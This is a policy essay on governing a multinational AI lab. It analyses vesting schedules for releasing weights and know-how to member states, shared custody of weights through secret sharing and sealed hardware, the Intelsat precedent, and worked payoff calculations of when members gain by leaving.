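On every estimate, a free model would already have matched the weights by the end of a one-year cliff. If free models lag by four months, a member that waited three months would lose three quarters of the time in which the weights were better than anything it could download. A rolling release would not change this, because each new model would lose the same share of its lead. Garicano and Rayo's calculation of the losses from delay leaves this one out, because the knowledge in their model never goes out of date. If a lab started some months behind the closed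 developers, as a partnership without the United States might, free models would catch up with it even sooner.

Know-how seems to spread less evenly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares open and closed models on the WeirdML benchmark. Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's Llama 3 405B. They were quicker with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open one, though it had not fully caught up. These dates show when rivals could produce a similar result, but they may have used their own methods to do so.

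Open releases also leave out much of the information about how the models were trained. None of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined included the full account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium was unusual in publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model. That model is not among the leaders the article names. A member that waited a year for the lab's training methods might therefore still receive something it could not get elsewhere, so the argument from lost value applies much more strongly to weights than to know-how.

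### Whether a state would join at all

The stay condition applies to members that have already joined. A state that is still deciding compares the lab's offer with what it could get today by buying access to a closed model or running an open one. It will join only if the lab's benefits, minus the state's contribution, are worth more than the better of those two alternatives.

Importing a model or using an open one costs little at first. Abecassis and colleagues expect the computing cluster for a leading model to cost over $20 billion by 2028, but they describe the upfront cost of imported models and the direct cost of open models as low. In September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index at 60% of the price, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. A state that paid billions into a lab and waited a year for the weights would get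 an older model for more money. It would be paying for control over the technology, but the vesting schedule would withhold that control in the years when the state most needed a reason to join.

The alternatives are weaker than the prices suggest. The *Blueprint* group warned in its November 2025 memo that some open models forbid military use and that security agencies would press for an end to the most capable open releases. In late July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, @IT reports, though Mozilla says that Washington then declined to impose a ban. Meanwhile, Moonshot has given K3 a stricter licence than its predecessor, and Meta has moved from open models to a closed one. Hardware also limits what a state can run. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, according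 to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. A state with so little hardware could not make much use of the lab's weights either.

If good open models keep appearing, weights released to members a year late are worth little and give them little reason to join or stay. If good open models stop appearing, late weights are well worth waiting for, but members have nothing comparable to run in the meantime. Staged release would therefore give members the strongest reason to stay when waiting hurts them most.

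The states with the best alternatives to membership are also likely to be the ones whose chips and researchers the lab needs most, and they could insist on full access as a condition of joining. The lab could meet this demand by varying access with membership status. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a few founding members with full access to the technology and a wider group that joins later with less access.

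### What Intelsat shared with its members

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model, shared technical information from the start. The United States led the world in communications satellites when it set up the organisation in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member had a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

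A company that won a contract to design or build the satellites generally had to disclose the inventions and technical data from the work. Any member, or any firm in its territory, could use them without paying royalties. If the contractor had included technology it already owned, members could use that on fair and reasonable terms as far as they needed to. They could also nominate technicians to help assess the designs. These rights had no waiting period, although a member could leave on three months' notice. Under the article on withdrawal, a departing member had to settle its share of the costs, but the article did not mention technical data.

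Intelsat restricted how members used information, not when they got it. The free licence covered only equipment for Intelsat's own satellites and the facilities that controlled them. Forethought describes members as having free access to all inventions and data, which is broader than the treaty's wording. The agreement excluded everything about launchers, which can also carry nuclear warheads, and American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain information from military satellite programmes. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 also let members use the inventions for other purposes, on terms agreed with the owner.

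The United States gained much from this arrangement. The system covered the globe by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. The voting rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the vote, and so a veto. In return, the United States had to promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements capped its vote at 40% and ended the American company Comsat's management role by 1979.

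Europe also became a competitor. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and the European rocket Ariane followed in 1979. Forethought does not trace these projects to the shared data. European governments had long run their own satellite research, and Europe built Ariane without American sharing, so it is unclear how much early sharing hurt the United States.

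Intelsat partly supports the case for early access. Access to the underlying technology was one of the main benefits for the European allies, along with a say in running the system. But they had considered threatening to build a rival and concluded that they lacked the technology, so they might have accepted slower sharing too. States today, by contrast, could turn to open models.

Intelsat's members also had a reason to stay that did not depend on withheld information. A government that left could keep the technical data, but the satellites remained joint property and it had no rocket to launch its own. A member that leaves an AI project with the model's weights can run the finished product itself if it has enough chips. It could also use the model on its own machines for any purpose without its partners noticing, whereas a company that misused Intelsat's designs would have had to build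 and launch a satellite.

### Hosted access from the first day

Supporters of staged release can reply that the lab could give all members hosted access on the first day and stage only the weights. This would remove most of the harm of delay, because every member would always be using the newest model. It would also make joining more attractive to an undecided state, which would get a leading model at once from a supplier in which it has a vote. This is one of the options that Abecassis and colleagues leave open to the founders.

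Full access from the first day does not make a member independent, because the host state could order the lab to cut that member off, as the American government ordered Anthropic to do with its foreign users in June 2026.

Hosted access also exposes how a member uses the model. A defence ministry's questions would pass through machines that another state controls, and they could reveal its plans even if nobody tampered with the answers. Abecassis and colleagues raise this danger about foreign computing providers in general, and also warn that a provider might alter the model's behaviour. They add that better hardware security could change their assessment, so this objection may weaken with time.

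A member with hosted access can adapt the model only as far as the lab allows. According to @IT, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models during a cyberattack, but their built-in safeguards blocked its requests. The company defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model without those restrictions. Modification is also useful outside cybersecurity. Researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. A lab could offer such tuning as a service, but the member would have to ask for it, and the lab would learn what the member wanted.

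The last loss is skill, because running a large model well takes practice. In the survey of developers that Tech.eu cites, only 51% of those who used open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models, a difference Mozilla attributes mainly to tools and trust. Intelsat had a similar difficulty with members that lacked the industry to benefit from its work. The *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) record that, at the talks on the permanent agreements, India proposed technical assistance for countries that could not compete for supply contracts, and Poland's observer complained that such countries paid twice for their late development. A member of an AI lab that first handled weights when they vested would spend part of the weights' short useful life learning to run them. It could practise on open-weight models while it waited, though,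 so lost skill is easier to make up for than lost independence or secrecy.

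## The case for keeping the weights in shared custody for good

Staged release and immediate release both end with every member holding a complete copy of the weights. The argument for permanent shared custody is that a lab cannot recall weights, so staged release only postpones the loss of control. Under shared custody, members would get hosted access to the models, a vote on how the lab uses them and a share of the profits, but never a copy of the weights.

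A rolling release partly answers this objection, since members would always be waiting for a newer model, but they would keep the older ones. The lab would lose few customers as a result, because free models overtake an old model within months. But if the lab fears that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, the old model will be as dangerous in five years as it is today, unless defences have improved.

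Shared custody also makes it easier to check how members use a model. Any international rule about use has to cover every machine that runs the model, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in a few physical places, such as the data centre that trained the model. Each copy handed to a government would add a place that the partners cannot watch and from which the weights might leak.

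There is also a commercial argument for shared custody. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that when a group pools its computers to train a model, contributors can recover their costs only if the model is available solely through the group, because anyone with all the weights could profit from it without the others. Garicano and Rayo's result that rivalry can lengthen training without limit also favours custody, at least among members who are nearly pure rivals.

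### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, applies shared custody to a joint lab. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each of the nine founders. Two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all the founders would also have access to the kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

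MacAskill wants the encryption and the switches in case the United States "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". Vesting mainly restrains junior members that might leave with a copy of the weights, but under this plan they have no copy to take, and the founder with the most machines could do the most damage.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, he describes a milder version suggested by Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A founder with 5% of the chips could remove only 5% of the project's computing power, and the American machines would keep running.

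His draft treaty mentions neither the encryption nor the switches. He has become more hesitant about the whole project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it is more likely that AI systems doing AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

### How secret sharing works

MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to divide control of the weights. Since the weights are a very large file, the simplest approach is to encrypt them with a short key and split the key.

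Suppose three countries want to split a key, the number 12, so that any two of them can rebuild it. They pick a random number, say 5, and draw the line f(x) = 12 + 5x. The first country receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 17, the second its value at x = 2, which is 22, and the third its value at x = 3, which is 27. Two points determine a line, so the first and third countries can work out that it rises by 5 at each step and follow it back to x = 0, where its value is 12. One country alone cannot do this, because a line through its single point could have any value at x = 0.

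Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number p, so that a single share gives no clue at all. As *FLSSM* (2025) sets out, a scheme that needs t shares to recover a secret s uses a curve with t − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍t−1₎x^(t−1) (mod p)

For MacAskill's rule, t would be 6 and each of the nine founders would hold one point on the curve. Any six could recover the key, and five together would learn nothing about it.

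However, giving each founder an equal share of the key would not match his voting rule. Under that rule, releasing the weights takes two thirds of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. With equal shares, six other founders could rebuild the key without the United States. The lab could restore the veto by issuing twelve shares, four to the United States and one to each other founder, and requiring nine to rebuild the key. The other eight founders together would then be one share short, and the United States would need five partners.

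### The machine that runs the model

Secret sharing protects weights only in storage. To run a model in the ordinary way, a computer has to decrypt the weights and hold them in readable form. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the machine's operator, or anyone with physical access to it, may be able to read them. If six founders approved a single run on an ordinary American machine, its operator could copy the weights and never need the founders' shares again. The machines that train the model hold the weights before anyone can encrypt them, so custody has to begin with training.

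With homomorphic encryption, as *Cerium* (2025) describes it, a user encrypts a question and the server computes an answer without being able to read either. This would address one objection to hosted access, that the host could read a defence ministry's questions. But the server still holds the weights unencrypted. Multi-party computation can protect both the questions and the weights. *SecureRouter* (2026) splits each secret number into two random shares, one for the user and one for the model's provider, who compute together without revealing their shares. According to *OTRO* (2026), both methods are still too slow for interactive use, and the most practical option today is sealed hardware.

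Sealed hardware, known in the industry as confidential computing, encrypts a running program's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. It also detects tampering and produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which others can check remotely. In a joint lab, each founder could release its key share only to a machine whose record showed the agreed software. The machine would rebuild the key in its encrypted memory, and its operator would run the model without seeing the weights.

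The seal slows the models only a little. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without it on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Well-configured systems answered users' requests about 1–3% more slowly, and training slowed by 10–13%. Poorly configured systems lost 30–40% of their speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an earlier study, found losses of 4–8% on the previous generation of chips. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the seal was secure and measured only the slowdown. They also tested a single machine, whereas training a leading model takes many connected machines.

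A trial in August 2026 came closer to what a joint lab would need. AVERI, an American organisation that audits AI, tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed machine. Google could not see the test questions and AVERI could not see the weights, as Google DeepMind (2026) explains. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports several gaps. Rewriting the model to use only public code proved too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed the record meant to verify the machine. The model ran on one chip, and most of the expense was for legal agreements and code review.

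Google owned both the model and the machine, so this trial did not hide weights from an operator, which a joint lab would have to do. A 2024 trial by Anthropic, the British government's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined used a cloud that none of them owned. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents it as proof that a government and a company can enforce shared control over a test. But the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published years before, so the trial did not protect any secret weights.

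Sealed hardware also shifts trust from the operator to the manufacturer, which signs the record. Asad and Grunseid used hardware from Intel and Nvidia in their tests, so a lab that relied on the same chips to protect itself from the United States would depend on two American companies. A state could also attack chips on its own territory with resources that few criminals have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years.

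Another approach avoids having a complete copy anywhere. Long and colleagues divide a model into consecutive blocks of layers and give each participant one block. To stop someone from collecting the blocks one by one, their method keeps changing the blocks in matching ways. In a toy version, the first block multiplies its output by 5 and the second divides its input by 5, so the model's answers stay the same. A minute later, the first multiplies by 35 and the second divides by 35. Someone who combined the old first block with the new second block would get answers that were wrong by a factor of 7. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers.

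On two small models, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left performance essentially the same. A change every 30 seconds made answers about 3% slower. An attacker who trained mismatched blocks to work together again needed at least 60% of the data needed to train from scratch.

This protection assumes that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. A host state with half of them would break that assumption if the system assigned blocks at random. The lab would instead have to reserve some blocks for machines outside the host state. A host that seized every computer on its territory would then have only part of the model, but every request would have to cross a border.

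### Sharing ownership instead of technology

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that governments, funds and individuals around the world buy shares in the one or more companies that build advanced AI, so that other countries own part of them instead of receiving the technology. In his example of a single American company, an ordinary share carries one vote, and shares in two other classes carry 10 and 1,000. The company could reserve these two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or for important founding parties. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of the company.

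Like the engineer's shares, a share in such a company is only a legal claim and does not enable its owner to run the model. Bostrom sees this as an advantage because law and custom already protect property, while a treaty organisation would take longer to set up and would have no such record of protection. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

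As a technical protection, he adds that each of M countries could hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would stop unless at least N messages arrived. With nine countries and N set at four, any six could halt the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not. N can be set so that no country has a veto alone. MacAskill's switches would not ensure this if each founder could use them independently.

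Bostrom would also place some data centres and weights abroad so that the United States could not seize everything at once. This conflicts with the advice to keep weights in as few places as possible, because each additional location gives thieves another target.

He acknowledges that the host government might restrict sales of advanced AI for military reasons. Foreign shareholders would then receive dividends from a technology their own countries could not use. He does not expect rivals such as China to give up their own projects in return for shares, though they might slow down a little. Taxes on the company's profits would go mainly to the host, so other governments have a reason to prefer a jointly owned organisation like Intelsat.

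### What could go wrong under permanent custody

The first drawback of shared custody is that members depend on their partners permanently, rather than for the few years it takes their weights to vest. Hosted access might satisfy a member that mainly wants a good model for its hospitals and tax office. Sealed hardware can hide that member's questions from the host, but the host could still switch the machine off.

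A minority could also block the project. If any t of n key holders can decrypt a model, then n − t + 1 can prevent it. When six of nine founders must agree, four can refuse and stop the lab from loading a new model. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% of the equity evenly, any four of them could do this with a combined 7.5%. They might refuse because of a real danger, or to win a concession on something else. A lower threshold makes blocking harder but makes it easier for a group to take the weights. The lab could use separate keys, with a low threshold for running a model inside sealed machines and a high one for releasing it.

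The most serious objection is that a host which seizes the machines may gain everything. American law might let the US government do this. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and may let the president direct the supply of computing power, although lawyers dispute how far these powers reach. Bostrom thinks AI companies would be more tempting targets than arms makers, because they might earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses.

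Shared custody makes a successful seizure more valuable to the host. If the host took over its half of the data centres while the model was running and broke the seal, it would have a complete copy of the model, which a kill switch used afterwards could not delete. If the lab had given every member the weights, the host would have gained only the machines, since the others would already have had the same model.

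The other members' options would then depend on how the lab had divided the key. With one share per founder, any six of the remaining eight could decrypt their own stored copy and run it on the computers outside the United States. Weighted shares that preserve an American veto would prevent this. The United States might insist on that veto as a condition of joining, and the other members would then lose their best protection against the United States.

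### Vesting inside a custody arrangement

Members' rights can vest while the weights stay in shared custody, as long as those rights don't include a copy of the weights. A new member might start with hosted access and a small share of the profits. After three years of following the rules, it could receive a share of the decryption key, which would give it a say in whether anyone may decrypt the next model.

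Key shares have an advantage over weights because the lab can make the shares worthless. If a member leaves, the lab encrypts its next model with a new key and gives the former member no share of it. The former member keeps its share of the old key, but that share reveals nothing on its own. A member that leaves could therefore lose even benefits that had already vested. However, a group of former members large enough to meet the old threshold could still open the old model if they had kept an encrypted copy. A key share also lets a member refuse consent but not use the model alone, so it would appeal most to a state that worries about what its partners might do.

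Votes could vest too. Neither MacAskill nor Bostrom proposes this, but both leave room for it. MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. The founders could agree in advance that the American share of the votes would fall by a set amount each year until then. Intelsat's members similarly reduced the American share through renegotiation. In a company like the one Bostrom describes, a country that had kept to the safety rules for some years could exchange ordinary shares for ones with ten votes.

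This would extend vesting to the host state, which would give up power gradually while the other members gained it for as long as they stayed. But a vote counts only if the host accepts the result, whereas a member that disagreed with the host could withhold its key share without asking anyone. A schedule that vested key shares first and votes later would therefore give members some protection before they had to rely on the host to honor votes.

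## How different schedules change the gain from leaving

Whether a vesting schedule keeps a member from leaving depends on what the member gets by staying and what it could take with it if it left. Nobody has measured these amounts for a joint AI lab, so this section's running example uses invented numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Only the general pattern could carry over to a real lab.

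Let one unit be the value to a member state of a year's full use of the lab's newest models through hosted access. The member pays dues of 0.3 a year, so each year of membership is worth 0.7 to it. A benefit that arrives a year from now counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today. Staying for good is therefore worth

0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.9² × 0.7 + … = 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7

A member that leaves loses hosted access and stops paying dues. With all the know-how the lab can pass on, the member could build and run models worth 0.8 a year after costs, or 8 in total. The annual value is below 1 because the lab's chips and most of its engineers stay behind. A member with less know-how earns less on its own, and if it can earn k a year alone, leaving is worth 10k.

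At the start of each year the lab releases the know-how that has vested, and the member then either pays that year's dues or leaves. We assume for now that know-how keeps its value and none of it leaks.

### A schedule with an end date

If the lab hands over everything at entry, the member gets 8 by leaving and 7 by staying, so it leaves at once, before it has paid any dues. An entry fee would not stop it, because the member loses the fee whether it stays or leaves. A deposit that the member lost on leaving would work if it were larger than 1, which is a little over three years' dues. But the lab or the host state would hold the deposit, and the member would have to trust them not to keep it.

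Suppose instead that the lab releases nothing in the first year (a one-year cliff) and then adds 0.2 a year until the member holds the full 0.8 in year five.

| Year | Know-how held | Leave now | Stay until year 5, then leave | Stay for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.66 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 7.73 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 7.81 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 7.90 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In year four the member could leave with 6. If it stays one more year, it gets 0.7 immediately and can leave with 8 a year later, which is worth 7.2 today, so waiting is worth 7.9. In year five it gains nothing by waiting longer, so it leaves. It could have planned this when it joined, because staying until year five and then leaving was worth 7.66 at that point, while permanent membership was worth only 7.

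The schedule helps the lab, which collects four years of dues and gets four years in which the member keeps to the rules. Those dues are worth 1.03 when the member joins, compared with 3 from a permanent member. But in year five the member faces the same choice it would have faced at entry, between 8 for leaving and 7 for staying. Any schedule with an end date only delays departure. If the last release comes n years after joining, the plan to take everything and leave is worth 7 + 0.9ⁿ at the start. With a ten-year schedule, the advantage over permanent membership shrinks to 0.35 and the lab collects about two thirds of the dues, but the member still leaves.

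The expert in Garicano and Rayo's model can eventually teach the novice everything she knows, because she loses nothing when a fully trained novice leaves. But a joint lab would lose a departing member's future dues and the member's restraint in using the technology.

The lab can also predict the departure. A member that holds 0.6 does better by staying, so the lab could keep it by withholding the final release. A complete schedule therefore ends with either the member leaving or the lab breaking its promise. Breaking the promise would hurt the lab if other members were waiting for their own releases, since they would expect the same treatment.

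### Keeping a reserve or cutting the dues

The lab can avoid this choice by announcing from the start that releases will stop at 0.6. Leaving is then never worth more than 6, so the member stays. The lab can also release everything and change the dues. The table compares these arrangements, along with one that rations hosted use.

| Arrangement | What the member does | Worth to the member at entry | Dues the lab collects, valued at entry |
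|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at entry | Leaves at once | 8 | 0 |
| Steps up to 0.8 | Leaves in year 5 | 7.66 | 1.03 |
| Steps up to 0.6 | Stays | 7 | 3 |
| Steps up to 0.8, with dues of 0.49 for four years and 0.2 afterwards | Stays, but only just | 7 | 3 |
| Steps up to 0.8, with hosted use also rationed | Leaves in year 5 | 5.85 | 1.03 |

A permanent reserve can be small. The member gains by leaving only if it can earn more than 0.7 a year alone, so the lab would have to hold back 0.1 of the 0.8, or an eighth of the know-how. Stopping vesting at 0.6 gives the lab some room for error. A government that expected to earn a sixth more from the know-how than the lab had estimated would then be indifferent between staying and leaving.

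Some professional firms may keep a reserve of this kind. Garicano and Rayo note that management consultancies train junior staff as generalists, though partners are usually specialists. They report that people in these firms say an associate should not become good enough at one type of problem to set up on his own. Their evidence is anecdotal. A lab could copy the practice by moving seconded engineers between teams, so that no member's staff learned the whole process of building a model. The engineers would then do less useful work, and the members would probably notice.

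Cutting the dues works because it raises the value of staying. With dues of 0.2 from year five, staying is worth 8, the same as leaving with everything. In Garicano and Rayo's model, an expert who keeps an asset the novice needs faces the same limit. If the novice can produce 80% as much without the asset, the expert can charge at most the remaining 20%. The lab in the example asks for 30%, so it loses the member.

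The lab can cut later dues without losing money by charging more at the start. Dues of 0.49 for four years and 0.2 afterwards have the same present value, 3, as dues of 0.3 forever. This is a small version of the backloading that Ray describes.

Fudenberg and Rayo explain why the heavy terms should come early. When a principal asks for more effort at some future date, the apprentice is more tempted to leave at every date before it, so the principal has to train him more slowly. In the best contract for the principal, the overwork is therefore greatest at the start and disappears by the end of the apprenticeship. A lab that instead tightened its rules once members held more know-how would make staying less valuable even before the change. Suppose that its releases stopped at 0.6 and that it planned to raise the dues from 0.3 to 0.4 in year six. Staying for good would then be worth 6.19 in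 year four instead of 7, and by year six it would be worth the same as leaving.

A member might doubt that the promised cut in its dues would ever come, because the others could find an excuse to expel it when the cut was due and admit a new member at the higher rate. Ray concedes that if a principal could replace agents freely, the terms could not improve over time. They can improve if future agents see how the principal treated earlier ones, or if replacing an agent is expensive. Both conditions would probably hold in a joint lab, because the members would watch each other's treatment closely and an expelled member would take its know-how with it.

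Ray raises a second difficulty that seems more serious for states. If the parties bargained afresh each year with the same relative strength, they would agree on the same terms each year, and the improvement would disappear. Governments do reopen agreements when bargaining power shifts. A member with all the know-how could demand lower dues by threatening to leave, so it might get the reduction anyway. The lab's problem would be collecting the higher early dues from a member that kept asking to renegotiate.

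### Rationing hosted use

A cautious lab might consider rationing hosted use as well as know-how. Suppose the member gets use worth 0.2 in its first year, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and full use from year five. In the first year it pays 0.3 for use worth 0.2. The use it loses over the first four years has a present value of 1.81 at entry, which lowers the value of permanent membership from 7 to about 5.2.

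The lab gets nothing in return for this loss. In year five the member still leaves, because leaving is worth 8 and staying is worth 7. In year four, waiting for the last release is worth 7.7, compared with 7.9 if the lab had not rationed use, so the member has slightly less reason to stay. A member that leaves loses all its hosted access but takes its know-how with it, so more generous access reduces the gain from leaving, while more generous know-how increases it.

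Rationing may also attract states that plan to leave and deter those that plan to stay. For example, a state that could run free open models worth 5.5 to it in total would join a lab that offered 7. If the lab rationed use, a state that meant to stay would get only 5.2 and would refuse, while one that meant to collect the know-how and leave in year five would get 5.85 and would join.

Rationing makes sense where use is itself dangerous, such as when a new member could turn a model with strong cyber skills against its partners. Hosted use then resembles the trust game in *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022). In each period, a principal chooses the size of a project, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. The payoffs grow with the size of the project, and only the agent knows how much it would gain from betrayal. A small first project limits the damage if the agent turns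 out to be hostile.

### The moment after a large release

In the five-year schedule, the lab's cliff lasts one year and the first release is small. Suppose the lab instead released nothing for four years and everything at the start of the fifth. The member would leave at the same time as under yearly steps, but the value of leaving would go from 0 to 8 in a single day. A member that would have lost everything by quitting the day before the release would have no reason to stay the day after, and the lab would not have seen how the member behaved with a smaller amount.

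The host also has an incentive to expel the member on a pretext, and it is strongest just before the release, when the member has paid 1.2 in dues and holds nothing it could take away. The host would then keep both the money and the know-how. Under yearly steps, the member would already hold 0.6 by that point. Acceleration clauses protect employees against a similar risk.

Smaller steps reduce both temptations. *Credibility*, a lecture outline based on a chapter of Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's book *Thinking Strategically*, lists "move in small steps" among the ways to make a promise believable. Its example is a contract for building a house. If the owner pays after each stage, the owner never has much money at risk and the builder is never owed for much work.

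Small steps do less to expose a hostile member. A state that could earn twice as much from the know-how as the lab believes would get 20k by leaving. In year three it could leave with 8, already more than the 7 it would get by staying for good. But if it waits for the final release it can leave with 16, a plan worth 14.3 in year three, so it pays its dues and behaves well for two more years. Such a member leaves early only when the next release would add less than about 11% to what it holds, because it loses about that much by waiting a year. The last step in the five-year schedule adds 33%. Good behaviour during a schedule is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, unless the member is impatient or a sudden crisis makes it want the technology at once.

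A long cliff would be safer for the lab in such a crisis. If a new government took office in year three and decided to leave regardless of the consequences, it would take 0.4 under the steps and nothing under a four-year cliff. But the cliff would weaken the member's trust in the lab, since the member would have to pay for four years before anything vested.

### When know-how goes out of date

So far a departing member has kept earning 0.8 a year forever. If its know-how lost 20% of its value each year, leaving with everything would be worth

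0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.9

against 7 for staying. The lab could hand over everything at entry and the member would stay. Much slower fading would also be enough. At 1.6% a year, leaving and staying are worth the same, so anything faster removes the gain.

The calculation assumes that the lab keeps improving, so that its newest models are always worth 1 a year, and that the departing member learns nothing new. A state with strong AI companies would renew some of its know-how after leaving. But weights may lose value faster than 20% a year, because free models soon catch up with them.

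When know-how fades quickly, the main danger is that a member leaves for a one-off prize, such as the gain from selling the technology to a rival of the lab or using it in a war. With fading of 20%, a member that held everything would leave only for a prize larger than about 4.1 (7 minus 2.9), so vesting would be unnecessary against smaller prizes.

If the prize is worth 5, leaving straight after a full release is worth 7.86, so the lab needs a way to withhold some access. A rolling release can do this if each new technique vests after a fixed wait, because a member that leaves then starts behind by the length of that wait. The table shows the value of leaving, both when the prize shrinks with the age of the know-how and when it does not.

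| Wait before each release | The prize fades by 20% a year | The prize never fades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| One year | 6.29 | 7.29 |
| Two years | 5.03 | 6.83 |

Staying is worth 7, so a one-year wait is enough to deter leaving for a prize that loses value over time, such as the price a rival would pay for the technology. A prize that keeps its value, such as a weapon that an old model could help to design, requires a two-year wait. If such a prize were worth 7 or more, no wait would be long enough, and the lab would have to withhold the relevant know-how permanently.

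A rolling release gives members more than a permanent reserve does, since everything reaches them eventually. But if the lab's progress stopped, members facing a one-year wait would have all its know-how within a year, and nothing would make it obsolete, so the choice would again be between 8 and 7.

Progress elsewhere matters as much. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) studies apprenticeships in which AI can do part of the novice's work. If a fully trained graduate using AI produces more than about 2.72 times (Euler's number) what AI produces alone, apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below that ratio, the master has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and apprenticeships may collapse. In a later version of the paper, the denominator of the ratio is the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

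In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, Rayo puts the question more simply: "which one is growing faster—the floor or the ceiling?" For a joint lab, the ceiling is what a member can do with the lab's newest models, and the floor is what anyone can do with free ones. A lab that only wants to cover its costs doesn't need a ceiling-to-floor ratio as high as 2.72. In the example, staying is worth 0.7 a year, so the lab keeps its members as long as the floor stays below 0.7, which means a ratio above 1.43. If free models were worth more than 0.7, a member would be better off leaving even with no know-how, so no vesting schedule could keep it in the lab.

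### Leaks and interruptions

Some unvested know-how will reach members, for instance through the engineers they send to the lab. If 60% of it leaks, a member that officially holds k can use k + 0.6 × (0.8 − k). A member with 0.6 vested could then earn 0.72 a year alone, so leaving would be worth 7.2.

That is more than the 7 the member gets by staying for good, but under the complete schedule it still has a reason to wait, because the final release is only a year away and waiting for it is worth 7.9. Even a 3% chance of receiving the release would make waiting slightly better than leaving in year four.

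Leakage weakens a permanent reserve much more. If the lab stopped releasing know-how at 0.6, the member would have no later release to wait for and would leave in year four with 7.2. To prevent this, the lab would have to stop at 0.4, where leaving is worth 6.4. A reserve that starts at 0.6 works only if no more than half of the unvested know-how leaks. If more than 87.5% leaks, the member would gain by leaving even if the lab released nothing.

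Interruptions also weaken the lab's hold, because they make staying less valuable. Hosted access may not deliver a steady 1 a year. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give the example of a model that Europe received and lost within ten days in June 2026. If a member loses a tenth of its use to such interruptions, or about five weeks a year, staying is worth only 6, so a member that had vested 0.6 would gain nothing by staying. A host state that cuts access now and then to show its authority would give the other members a reason to leave.

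### Release by date or by verified compliance

All the schedules so far reward a member for staying, but a member can stay and still break the rules. The lab could release know-how on fixed dates and stop only if someone proved a breach, or it could hold back each release until inspectors confirmed that the member was complying.

Suppose a member can gain 0.15 a year by secretly using the models for something the rules forbid. If inspectors catch the member, the lab expels it before the next release, and it keeps only what has vested. With releases that stop at 0.6, the expelled member loses 7 − 10k, a year later. To deter this misuse, the chance of being caught each year must be at least 0.15 / (0.9 × (7 − 10k)).

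| Year | Know-how held | Cost of expulsion a year later | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 onwards | 0.6 | 1 | 16.7% |

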